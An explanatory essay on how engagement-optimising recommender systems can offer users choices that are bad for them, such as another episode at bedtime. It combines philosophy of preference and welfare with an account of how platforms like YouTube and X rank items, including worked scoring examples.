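# Engagement-Optimising Algorithms and Choices That Are Bad for the User

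## Another episode at bedtime: the problem in outline

Streaming services, social networks and video apps use software to decide what each person sees next. Much of this software predicts what a person will click, watch or share, and puts the most likely items first. This is usually convenient, since few people want to search thousands of titles by hand. But sometimes the item a person is most likely to choose is one they have good reason to refuse, and the software still offers it.

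A viewer plans to go to sleep at 10:30 because her alarm goes off at 6:30. At 10:30 an hour-long episode of a series ends, and her streaming service offers the next one. She watches it and one more, then turns off the light at 12:30. In the morning she is tired and regrets staying up.

The service and the viewer have different information about that night. The service has a record of two more episodes, both watched to the end, which looks like success. Netflix's public account of how its recommendations work lists data such as which titles a member starts and finishes, how long she watches, how she rates them, what device she uses and what time of day it is. The list does not include her plan, her alarm or her regret. A thumbs down would not convey them either, because she liked the series. The viewer already knew about the plan and the alarm, and by morning she also knew she had lost two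 of her eight hours of sleep.

Psychologists call her part in this "bedtime procrastination". *Bedtime procrastination* (Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues, 2014) defines the term as failing to go to bed at the intended time when no external circumstance prevents it. *Sleepless in Germany*, which validates the German version of a questionnaire on the habit, cites a rate of about 20% for high bedtime procrastination among university students aged 18 to 27.

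A system that learns only from behaviour will tend to repeat the 10:30 offer, because its data include the user's choice to watch but not the reasons against it. This can happen even when the people who run the system mean well. Researchers cannot determine from theory alone how much unwanted viewing results, how much sleep users lose or which remedies reduce the unwanted viewing, and they have only partly answered these questions by experiment.

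### The terms, applied to the viewer

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by researchers from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC among others, points out that such a system often works without any query from the user. The viewer's series appeared on her home screen one evening without her searching for it. Choosing what to offer her at 10:30 was simpler, since episode five follows episode four for everybody. The important part at that moment is the interface, meaning how the next episode appears and how much effort it takes to decline. The problem includes both the ranking and the interface.

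Engagement is measured use of a service, such as watch time, clicks, shares and session length. Stray and colleagues define it more narrowly, as behaviours that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that are "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. That correlation is an assumption and may not hold in every case. Two hours of unbroken viewing is a strong engagement signal, and on most evenings it probably means that the viewer is having a good time, but on this evening it did not.

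Engagement optimisation is the practice of choosing items and design features to raise measured engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for platforms and US policymakers, describes it as maximising the predicted chance that users will click, like, share or stream, and notes that this suits businesses funded by advertising. A subscription service has a somewhat different interest, because it needs to keep members from cancelling and earns no direct income from an extra hour of use. Still, Reed Hastings of Netflix once said that "our competitors include Snapchat, YouTube, sleep, etc." *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) opens with this remark.

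Netflix's own description begins with the likelihood that a member will enjoy a title and ends with improving the prediction of what the member is "most likely to watch". Neither target is right for the bedtime viewer. She watched the episodes and enjoyed them, but they took the place of something she needed more.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The viewer revealed a preference for the episode over sleep at 10:30 and again at 11:30, but if she had answered a survey at dinner or at breakfast, she would have put sleep first. Platforms do run such surveys. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks people to evaluate earlier recommendations. Stray and colleagues warn that survey answers change with the wording of the question and that people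 lean towards replies others would approve of. For example, someone may say she wants an early night because that seems the respectable answer.

A third idea is useful here, the reflective preference, which is what a person would want for herself after calm and informed thought. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) uses the phrase "considered preferences" for something very close, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. The viewer had the information and could have gone to bed, so if she lacked anything, it was self-control. *Recommended Selves* (2026) adds that people also have second-order preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be less easily drawn in by a screen. It argues that nobody can infer these from behavioural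 data. For example, two viewers can have identical viewing histories even if one is quite happy with her late nights and the other is sick of them.

"Good reason to refuse" also needs a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in describing a normative reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. The viewer had reasons to watch, because the episode was good and she wanted to know what happened next. She also had a reason to stop, because six hours of sleep is too little for her before a working day. What she ought to do depends on which side outweighs the other. The encyclopedia distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons, which are the ones a person acts on. The alarm hardly motivated the viewer compared with the cliffhanger, but it was still the weightier reason, because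 a consideration can count against watching whether or not she feels its force.

The user's interest is what makes the user's life go better, as distinct from what the user picks at a given moment. Philosophers disagree about what that consists in. Defenders of recommender systems usually bypass this disagreement by treating satisfied preferences as the measure of welfare. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) challenges that justification.

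Staying up late is not always a mistake. A person on holiday can rightly decide at 10:30 that she would rather see the end of the series. Suh (2026), in *Why we postpone sleep*, raises the possibility that some people put off bed for a good reason, waiting until they are less wound up and can fall asleep more easily. Lukoff and colleagues found in design sessions with 13 YouTube users that people who opened the app just to relax were content to let it take control. The bedtime viewer differs from these people because she had a plan, could have slept, and still thought the next day that the plan was the better idea.

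### The host and the bowl of chips

A company's greed may not be needed to explain the lost sleep. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a comparison in which nobody is greedy. A guest at a party sits in front of a bowl of potato chips and, before he knows it, has eaten nearly all of them. His host notices, concludes that he must love chips, and refills the bowl, though he may have been hoping she would put it somewhere else. He eats those too, and goes home feeling that he had too many.

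The host's one mistake is inferring what the guest wanted from what the guest ate. Kleinberg and colleagues, in a poster on the same work, call this the "crucial revealed preference assumption". The host's kindness makes matters worse, because a lazier host would have left the bowl empty and the guest would have stopped eating.

Kleinberg and colleagues then put an online platform in the host's place and assume that it aims only at its users' welfare. The platform can observe how long people stay but has little or no data on what they get out of staying, so it uses time spent as a measure of benefit. An outsider with no stake in the business would have the same problem. If a user installs a browser plug-in to re-rank a feed for her own benefit, and the plug-in has only her past activity to work from, it too will end up favouring whatever engages her most. The full argument rests on a mathematical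 model that divides a person into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, and counts the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. That substantive assumption fits a viewer who regrets her evening better than it fits someone who merely feels she ought to regret it.

Kleinberg and colleagues left profit out as a choice of method, and they do not suggest that platforms ignore it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes companies that reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and investors who reward companies for large audiences. Those pressures are real, but the chips example shows that removing them would not be enough, because a perfectly benevolent streaming service with the same data could still conclude that a user who finished two episodes had spent those two hours well.

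Behaviour is good evidence of value for some items and poor evidence for others. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it all night without doing any harm. Online, the calculus tutorial with the most views may well be the best one, while a clickbait headline can get many views and be worth very little. Banning chips from the house would be an overreaction. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such goods need not be like cigarettes, for which a ban might be the best policy.

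The bedtime case complicates the food comparison because the episode is not junk. The viewer would have enjoyed it without regret at seven in the evening, but by 10:30 watching it meant losing sleep. A service that sorted its catalogue into good and bad shows, however carefully, would still miss this effect of timing.

The comparison also overstates what the platform knows and understates what it can do. A host can see the guest's face or ask him. But no host can engineer a chip to suit one particular guest, whereas a platform can search a huge stock of material for the items that this user will find hardest to leave.

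### Deception, addiction and harm to others

The bedtime viewer knew the series, the length of the episode and the time, and she got exactly what the screen offered. Better labelling would help people who are misled by an offer, such as readers who click on a headline promising a startling photograph and find a page of advertisements, but it would not help her. If she was wrong about anything, it was about herself, perhaps in believing at 10:30 that she would stop after one episode.

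It is harder to say whether she chose freely. In the ordinary sense she did, because she had time to press stop, knew how to, and faced no threat or trick, even if the design made it easier to keep watching than to stop. UChicago CS, the University of Chicago's computer science department, opens its account of a study of streaming services with almost the same evening. A viewer plans to watch one episode and then go to bed, but the next one starts before she can stop it. The department then asks how many of the choices she really made herself. That is a fair question about autoplay, the feature that starts the next video unless the user intervenes.

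People often describe evenings like hers as addiction. In February 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in a Los Angeles lawsuit that depended partly on that word. Fox Business' *Instagram chief compares 'addictive' platform to Netflix binge-watching during trial testimony* reports that he told jurors he had surely called himself addicted to a Netflix show after he "binged it really late one night", but did not think this was clinical addiction. He used the term "problematic use", which he explained as "spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about", and he said this definitely happens (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of ‘addiction’ to describe smartphones*).

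Mosseri had an obvious interest in drawing the line where he did, and the jury went on to find Meta and YouTube negligent (Axios, *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). But the line does not depend on him. The World Health Organization recognises a diagnosis of gaming disorder, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as a pattern of impaired control over gaming, gaming that takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. The pattern must also be severe enough to significantly impair areas such as family life, education or work, and would normally have been evident for at least 12 months. One late night falls far short of that, as would a fair number of late nights if the viewer's job and friendships stayed intact.

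Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 US adults about Instagram and found that users may overestimate how addicted they are. Their findings suggest that for most people excessive use comes from habit, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. Kleinberg and colleagues treat addiction separately because formal models of addictive substances include how past consumption changes a person's physiology, and so changes the value of consuming or abstaining later. The pull of one more chip or one more episode needs no such history. A person with a clinical addiction may well face the viewer's problem in a worse form, but many people who are not ill face it too.

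Much of the public argument about recommender systems concerns harm to people other than the user. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's list of harms linked to engagement optimisation includes polarisation and the spread of harmful information alongside overuse and reduced satisfaction. Someone who clicks on and shares a false rumour may be content with doing so, both at the time and on reflection, while other people are harmed. In the bedtime case, the viewer's choice harms the viewer herself. This affects which remedies are reasonable. A platform can take down a dangerous video to protect everyone, but nobody has grounds to take down episode five, because the viewer's neighbour, who has the next day off, can watch the same two hours that night and lose nothing by it.

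## What makes a chosen option bad for the person who chose it

When a streaming service offers the viewer an episode and she takes it, the service seems to have done her a favour. The reasoning behind that impression has three steps:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. Satisfying people's preferences makes them better off.
3. So offering people what they will choose benefits them.

Khosrowi and Beck find this kind of reasoning behind the usual account of recommender systems, in which the software estimates what users prefer and then recommends good items. They call the justification "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, researchers lack a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and rely instead on economic theories that decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have contradicted.

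### From choice to preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the idea that AI systems should simply satisfy people's preferences, lists three meanings of "prefer": being disposed to choose one option over another, liking it more, and judging it better all things considered. The viewer was disposed to choose the episode, since she chose it, and she probably liked it more than brushing her teeth. But she never judged that two episodes were worth two hours of sleep. The argument infers a preference from her choice, which works only if "prefer" means being disposed to choose, and then infers a benefit from that preference, which works only if the word means something closer to a considered judgment.

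The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that nobody can reliably infer a person's preferences from her actions alone, and that one also needs "introspection and discussion". The philosopher Étienne Brown applies this point to recommender systems in *Recommended Selves*. He imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. He might enjoy such videos and want more of them, or he might think both videos a waste of time and want something else entirely. He might have watched to be annoyed, or stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. A system that records only behaviour would record the same thing in each case.

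Some models of choice allow for mistakes. The most common one in machine learning, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the expected utility of c. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always picking the best option. Suppose the viewer watches on nine nights out of ten. The odds are nine to one, so β times the difference in utility between watching and sleeping must equal the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. For any positive β, this implies that she values watching more, so the model can explain her one early night as a mistake but not the nine late ones.

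Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such models treat human errors as random when they are systematic. They also cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that, without further assumptions about how people make mistakes, one cannot rule out from a person's behaviour even the absurd hypothesis that she is acting to frustrate her own preferences.

### From preference to benefit

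Even if the viewer really did prefer the episode, it could still have been bad for her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who denies that satisfying a preference is itself part of well-being. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, because people usually choose with their own good in mind and have reasonable beliefs about it. The evidence is weaker when their beliefs are false, when they knowingly put something else ahead of their own interest, or when inertia, short-sightedness or weakness of will distorts the preference. A woman who stays up with a lonely friend to watch a film he loves gets what she prefers and makes no mistake, but she may still be worse off. The bedtime viewer, by contrast, was not giving up sleep for anyone else.

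In the minimal sense that economists use, a preference is only a ranking of two options, so a person can have one without a good reason for it. Infante and colleagues describe a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. The cake's position explains why he prefers it, but gives him no reason to eat it.

Consistency doesn't supply the missing reason either. Expected utility theory, the standard formal theory of rational choice, requires a person's preferences to fit together and describes how to act on them. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it does not settle where those preferences should come from. Someone who ranks any episode above any amount of sleep, every night, can satisfy the theory and still have no good reason for that ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose treating preferences as products of a person's values and reasons.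 On their model, she first evaluates the options in several respects, then weighs those respects against each other where she can, and then decides. At 10:30 the viewer could evaluate the episode as exciting and sleep as restorative without weighing one against the other.

Even if both premises held, the conclusion would need more support. An offer benefits someone only if she does better with it than without it, and without the offer this viewer would have gone to bed. The service also has to predict what she will choose, often from the behaviour of similar users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which studies suggestions of places to visit, warns that "behavioral similarity is not welfare similarity". Two people may go to the same places but differ in how much travel they will put up with for an outing. The paper proposes that when a suggestion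 may well leave the user worse off, the system should make a safer one, or make none and let her choose for herself. For the viewer at 10:30, that could mean leaving the screen blank after the credits.

### Four standards for "bad for the user"

If choice does not settle what is good for the viewer, one possible standard is her second-order desires, or what she wants to want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this idea to describe an addict who wants the drug, wants not to want it, and becomes a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". Brown argues that recommender systems produce a milder version of this conflict because they learn from clicks and viewing time. *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (Schuster and Lazar, 2024) gives the example of a reader who falls for clickbait headlines and would rather not be the kind of person who does. By this standard,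 the second episode was bad for the viewer because she wanted to watch it but wished she didn't want to.

This standard is appealing because the objection to the episode comes from the viewer herself. But a second-order desire can be a passing thought or a bad idea, and people sometimes form one only when somebody asks. Brown's example is a lawyer who discovers that she wants to be a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. He accepts that people partly create such desires, and adds that the desires should fit a way of living in which that particular person would flourish. That is sensible, but it adds a test beyond the person's second-order desires.

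A second standard is what the viewer would prefer if she had full information and reasoned well. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, also assume complete attention and self-control. Their stated aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well for someone who would drop a series on learning that its last season is terrible. It works less well for the bedtime viewer, because she lacked self-control. With perfect self-control, she could watch ten minutes and switch off, so she might reasonably want to start the episode, but that preference would be poor advice for someone who cannot stop.

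Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preference a partial solution for another reason. It suits cases where people change their minds because they learn something, but preferences also drift and adapt to surroundings, including addictive ones. A person who has come to want to watch television until one in the morning is no better informed than she was before, so we cannot tell from information alone which of her preferences should count.

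Judging the choice by experienced well-being avoids the question of which preference counts. On this standard, the episode was bad for the viewer if the groggy day outweighed the two enjoyable hours, making her life feel worse overall. This is hard to measure because most data on happiness come from people's own reports, and Infante and colleagues note that these reports depend on what people are attending to when they answer. If the viewer is asked about last night over breakfast, when she is tired, she will be thinking about being tired. People also care about some things for reasons other than how they feel. She may want to be alert for her daughter's school play even if a drowsy afternoon would be just as pleasant.

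The last standard concerns reasons that do not depend on desire, such as the viewer's need for sleep before a working day. Schuster and Lazar similarly describe prudential norms of attention. Someone who ignores the time will miss her three o'clock meeting, and if she does so regularly she may damage her career. *From Engagement to Empowerment* proposes judging recommender systems by the capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be. On this approach, a system could fail even a user who is content with it.

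A desire that survives both reflection and information can still fail two of the four standards. It fails the standard of experienced well-being if acting on it makes the person feel worse overall. Even if she feels fine, she may have reasons against acting on it that don't depend on her desires. This last standard is the most contested. Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that every reason for action depends on some desire, and they would say that the viewer has reason to sleep because she wants to do her job well. She has reason to sleep on either view, but on the Humean view someone who didn't want to do her job well would lack that particular reason.

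### Five harder cases

Another episode was probably bad for the bedtime viewer by all of these standards. The table lists five people whose cases are less obvious.

| Person | Second-order desires | Informed preference | Experienced well-being | Reasons independent of desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fan who stays up for a finale and is glad of it | Not bad | Not bad | Depends on how rough the next day is | Not bad, if little hangs on that day |
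| A nurse who watches after a night shift | Not bad, if she still sleeps enough | Same | Same | Same |
| An insomniac who watches at 1 a.m. | Bad, if she hates needing it | Depends on whether it delays sleep | Probably better than lying awake | Depends on whether it delays sleep |
| A man who thinks all leisure is waste | Bad | Bad, unless facts change his mind | Good, apart from the guilt | Not bad |
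| A teenager who sleeps five hours and regrets nothing | Not bad | Unclear | Bad, if his days suffer | Bad |

The fan loses as much sleep as the bedtime viewer. But she wanted to see the ending with everyone else, before anyone could spoil it, and a month later she would do it again. Even if a careful diary showed that the next day's misery slightly outweighed the fun, it would be odd to tell her on that basis that she had made a mistake. People accept some discomfort for occasions they care about, and a standard based only on feelings leaves out their reasons for accepting it.

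The nurse's case mainly shows how the standards could be misapplied. Whether her viewing is bad for her depends on how long she has until she must get up, not on the time of day. She gets home at seven in the morning, watches until nine and sleeps until five, so a rule against viewing before sleep would wrongly count her viewing as bad for her. If she had to collect a child at two, the same two hours would cut into her sleep as they do for the bedtime viewer, but a rule against late viewing would not cover her because she watches in the morning.

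The insomniac may lose no sleep by watching the episode, because she would have lain awake for that hour anyway. Or it may keep her awake when she would otherwise have fallen asleep. She may not know which. She may also despise herself for needing the television, but here her second-order desire is a bad guide, because the television may help her even if she is ashamed of needing it.

The man who objects to all leisure is a more serious problem for that standard. He watches one episode at eight in the evening, with nothing due the next day, gets a full night's sleep and still feels he has let himself down. He wishes he didn't want such evenings. Schuster and Lazar's clickbait example includes caring about "being productive" as one ground for a higher-order preference. That is often a good ground, but an ideal of constant productivity can be mistaken. If he holds it because he believes that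 rest lowers his output, evidence might change his mind. If he thinks that life should contain only work, he can know every relevant fact and still keep the ideal. A service that helped him live up to it would make his life worse, even though he fully approved of it.

The teenager's case poses the opposite problem. He dozes through his morning lessons, is learning little, and doesn't want to change. His late nights don't frustrate any second-order desire, so such a desire can't explain why they would be bad for him. He might want to change if he fully understood what he was missing at school, or he might still not care. If late nights are bad for him, the best explanation is that sleep and education matter for his life whether or not he currently cares about them.

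These cases favour the view that an option is bad for someone because of the reasons against it, and that desires, informed preferences and feelings are evidence about those reasons. Regret counts when there is a real reason for it, as with the sleep the bedtime viewer lost, but not in the case of the man who cannot rest. However, anyone who applies this account has to judge other people's reasons and may judge them badly, a risk that the other accounts partly avoid.

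### The morning self and the evening self

The strongest challenge to everything above is that the viewer may have no true self that her choices could go against. Infante and colleagues make this challenge to economists who practise what they call preference purification. These economists treat inconsistent choices as errors, try to work out what the person would have chosen without them, and use the corrected preferences to measure her welfare. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside faulty psychological shells, and that psychology does not support this view.

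One of their examples comes from a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. Workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. The time of day when someone chooses is not a good reason to want a different snack next week, so the pattern looks irrational. But it does not show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the right choice.

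Better reasoning might not settle the question either. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but otherwise has the same feelings as Joe in the cafeteria. SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake affects his pleasure and how fruit affects his health. Suppose his reasoning still doesn't determine which is worth more overall. Then he makes no logical error by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does, and removing every error from his reasoning has not revealed one underlying preference.

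Hausman replied that no inner agent is necessary. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is enough evidence that health matters more to him than cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer that Joe regrets the cake when he notices his waistline in the mirror, but when he is hungry in the cafeteria he thinks that life should have room for small pleasures and spontaneity. If he had brought too little money for cake, he would have regretted that instead. Asking Joe which version is his true self does not help, since his answer may also depend on the situation he is in when asked.

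The same goes for the bedtime viewer. At breakfast she is tired and wishes she had slept more. At 10:30 the night before, she was absorbed in a story and thought it was worth one short night. If a timer had switched off the television, she might have lain in bed annoyed at having been so rigid. Calling her evening choice a mistake because she regretted it at breakfast may only favour her morning judgement over her evening one.

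The objection is right that regret alone proves little, particularly when people voice it just as they feel the consequences most. But it does not support defending the 10:30 offer on the ground that the viewer chose it. If preferences shift with the setting, the service that arranges the setting has helped to produce the preference it then claims to satisfy. Infante and colleagues do suggest that economists might respect people's choices without appealing to any preferences behind them, and that people who know their choices depend on context might still want others to respect those choices. This supports leaving the viewer free to watch, but it does not show that watching was good for her.

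One reply to the objection appeals to consistency among the viewer's attitudes rather than to an inner self. At 10:30 she still intends to be rested for work, believes that she must go to bed now to manage that, and knows that nothing prevents her. If she keeps watching, she is inconsistent by her own standards. But she could restore consistency either by going to bed or by giving up on being rested, and consistency is no reason to prefer one over the other. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which presents an impossibility result, finds a similar division among theories of welfare. Some use consistency across contexts to infer which preferences should count, and others use consumer sovereignty.

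A better reply is that she may have thought the choice was wrong even as she made it. Joe changes his judgment when he moves from the mirror to the cafeteria, but many people who stay up late do not change theirs. They think "I should go to bed" while the next episode is loading, and watch it anyway. Their judgment that evening is the same as it will be in the morning, but they don't act on it. The bedtime viewer may have been in this position by 11:30. If she had told herself an hour earlier that she would watch just one episode, watching the second went against a decision she had made that same evening, on the same sofa, with the same cliffhanger in mind. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two competing systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. A viewer who keeps setting a bedtime, missing it and setting it again resembles them in this way,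 even though she is not an addict. Economists call one common cause of such reversals present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now.

In another group of cases, a choice can still be judged bad because the alternative is better on almost any view. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has made a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity. Watching episode five tonight and watching it tomorrow at seven can be nearly as alike. The episode will still be there tomorrow, and the viewer can watch it then without losing sleep. She gives up only finding out tonight what happens. Unless that matters a lot to her, she can see that waiting is better without consulting her true self. The fan's finale is different because by tomorrow everyone will be talking about the ending.

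It may also be a mistake to treat the two selves as rivals with equal claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss adding up the preferences of a person's "time-slices", the successive stages of her life, and note that nobody knows how to weigh past, present and future stages against each other. The idea also neglects what makes the stages one person. The woman at breakfast has to get through the day on six hours' sleep, which is bad for her even if her view of the evening is no more authoritative than the view she had on the sofa.

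Regretting a choice does not always show that it was bad for the person who made it. A viewer might sincerely judge each evening that the episode is worth watching, sincerely judge each morning that it was not, and suffer no great harm either way. There may be no fact about which judgment is correct, and a service that acted on the morning judgment would be imposing a preference on her. A man who thinks all leisure is a waste has even less claim to have a service act on his disapproval, because the disapproval is mistaken.

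The objection about selves does not apply to the teenager, because his evening and morning selves both want to stay up. For the same reason, nobody who stops him can claim to be acting on his deeper wishes. Infante and colleagues compare nudging with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. Chocolate is pleasant, and the child wants it for every reason he can understand, so he is not making a mistake. The parent openly overrules him for his own good. A parent who takes away the teenager's tablet at ten is doing something similar, and may be right to. Whether the law should restrict the offer itself is a separate question.

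## How a ranking system turns past behaviour into the next offer

The offer the viewer gets at 10:30 is the result of a sequence of automatic steps that narrows the whole catalogue to a few titles on her screen. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual sequence from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Services differ in the details, and some merge or repeat steps, but the outline is much the same at most large ones.

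| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Every item on the service | The permitted items, some with a flag for a lower position |
| Candidate generation | The permitted items and the user's history | A few hundred items that might interest her |
| Scoring | Those items, her history, and context such as her device | One number for each item |
| Re-ranking | The items in order of score | The same items, reordered for variety |
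| Display | The reordered list | A screen of titles, sometimes with advertisements |
| Logging | Her response to the screen | Records of what she played, ignored, finished and rated |
| Retraining | Old and new records | Updated predictions for the next offer |

Platforms usually moderate each item once for all users. Automated filters look for material such as nudity or health misinformation, and either remove it or lower its ranking. Episode five passes these filters because it breaks no rule.

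Candidate generation is the first personalised step. A social network can begin with recent posts from the accounts a user follows. Services like Netflix, where users don't follow accounts, typically run a smaller, faster version of their scoring model over the whole catalogue. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of a paper by Google engineers, explains how YouTube did it. The system stored each video as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for the videos a user had watched, and combined the result with the user's search history and some demographic and geographic details. A neural network turned these into a list of numbers for the user, and the system picked the videos whose lists matched it best. The engineers got the best results by training the network to predict the next video a user watched, rather than a random one hidden from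 the user's history. People usually watch episodic series in order, so the order of viewing helps predict what they will watch next.

More recently, YouTube has adapted large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to the same job. *PLUM* (Yi, Baugher and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to take a user's context and generate identifying codes for videos to recommend. The paper reports that the model found substantially better candidates than a heavily tuned production system, and describes the methods that allow a launch to billions of users.

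Re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page has penalised successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos can appear close together. Such rules keep one series from filling the viewer's home screen, but they have little effect on what follows an episode she is already watching. According to YouTube's help page on recommendations, its system chooses what comes next based mainly on the current video, whereas the homepage relies mainly on watch history.

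The service then logs her response. YouTube tells video makers that its system learns from what viewers watch, ignore and dismiss, and from how much of each video they watch. If the viewer goes to bed at 10:30, the service records the end of a session, just as it would if she had been bored or her internet connection had failed. If she stays up, it records two completed episodes. When the service retrains its model on those viewings, they affect her recommendations and those of strangers, because services also predict from people with similar habits.

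### From clicks to watch time

What a system learns from these records depends on the outcome its designers train it to predict. In early 2011 YouTube's recommendation team put video views above everything else. According to Business Insider, engineers set a learning system to maximise clicks and viewing numbers rose sharply, but when they studied users' behaviour they found they had built a "machine-learning monster". Viewers click before they have seen any of the video, so a misleading thumbnail can get as many clicks as a good programme.

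In 2012 YouTube changed the target to watch time, first for suggested videos and then, as it announced to video makers, for search. By 2016 its scoring model predicted expected watch time, the average number of minutes people will watch a video when the system shows it to them. The model used weighted logistic regression, in which each video shown but not clicked counted once and each clicked video counted in proportion to the minutes watched.

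In a made-up example, a system shows a celebrity clip and a drama 1,000 times each. The clip gets 100 clicks, but each viewer gives up after one minute. The drama gets only 20 clicks, but each viewer watches for 50 minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the clip first, 10% to 2%. The weighted method divides minutes watched by ignored showings, which gives the clip 100/900, or 0.11, and the drama 1,000/980, or 1.02. These ratios are close to the true averages of 0.1 and 1 minute per showing, and they put the drama well ahead.

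The new target was an improvement for people whom headlines had fooled. The bedtime viewer is not one of them, and her extra hour now counts as a gain. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube said that it favoured suggestions that would increase viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Under that rule, an episode with a cliffhanger could also be credited for the episode that people watch after it.

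The same post says that if viewers watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". This still infers satisfaction from consumption, though watch time is better evidence than clicks because people do abandon videos they dislike. Fortune (2019) reports a different complaint, from critics inside and outside the company, that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By then YouTube was developing a measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work.

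### What platforms disclose now

YouTube currently says its system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. It lists satisfaction surveys, likes, dislikes and requests not to see a channel again among its signals, and says the system learns from over 80 billion signals a day. Search Engine Journal reports that click-through rate and watch time remain important alongside the surveys.

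X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its ranking system. PPC Land dates the first release to 20 January 2026, and X (2026) describes an expanded version released that May. The system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, removes duplicates and posts by blocked authors, and passes the remainder to a neural network derived from the language model Grok. For each post, the network predicts the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, including liking, replying to, sharing or dwelling on the post, as well as blocking its author or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to score the post. It then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and sorts all the posts by score.

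The company also says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning any property a programmer had picked out as relevant. The network instead learns which properties matter from sequences of past engagement. Such a model could therefore exploit a weakness in its users without any employee having thought of it.

### Scoring two videos at 11:30 pm

Most large platforms whose methods are public use a weighted sum of this kind. Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified version, which *Recommended Selves* reproduces with its weights. The part that concerns engagement is:

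Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time)

Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this item if she sees it, and the other two are defined the same way. Dwell time is how long she spends on the item. The weights are illustrative, and no platform has confirmed using them.

Suppose the viewer opens a video app at 11:30 pm and the system is choosing between a calm talk and a drama that ends on a cliffhanger. The predictions in the table are invented, and dwell time is in units of 20 minutes. The predicted viewing time is ten minutes (0.5 units) for the talk and thirty minutes (1.5 units) for the drama.

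| Term | Weight | Calm talk: prediction | Calm talk: points | Cliffhanger: prediction | Cliffhanger: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.5 | 6.00 |
| **Total** | | | **2.23** | | **6.21** |

The system ranks the cliffhanger first, although the viewer is twice as likely to press "like" on the talk. Dwell time supplies about 90% of the talk's score and 97% of the cliffhanger's. Even if the system were certain that she would press "like" on the talk, the talk's score would rise only to 3.13. Different weights or units could change the result, so it matters who sets them and for what purpose. According to Thorburn and colleagues, some companies use an algorithm to choose weights that raise a single overriding measure, such as the share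 of users who keep coming back.

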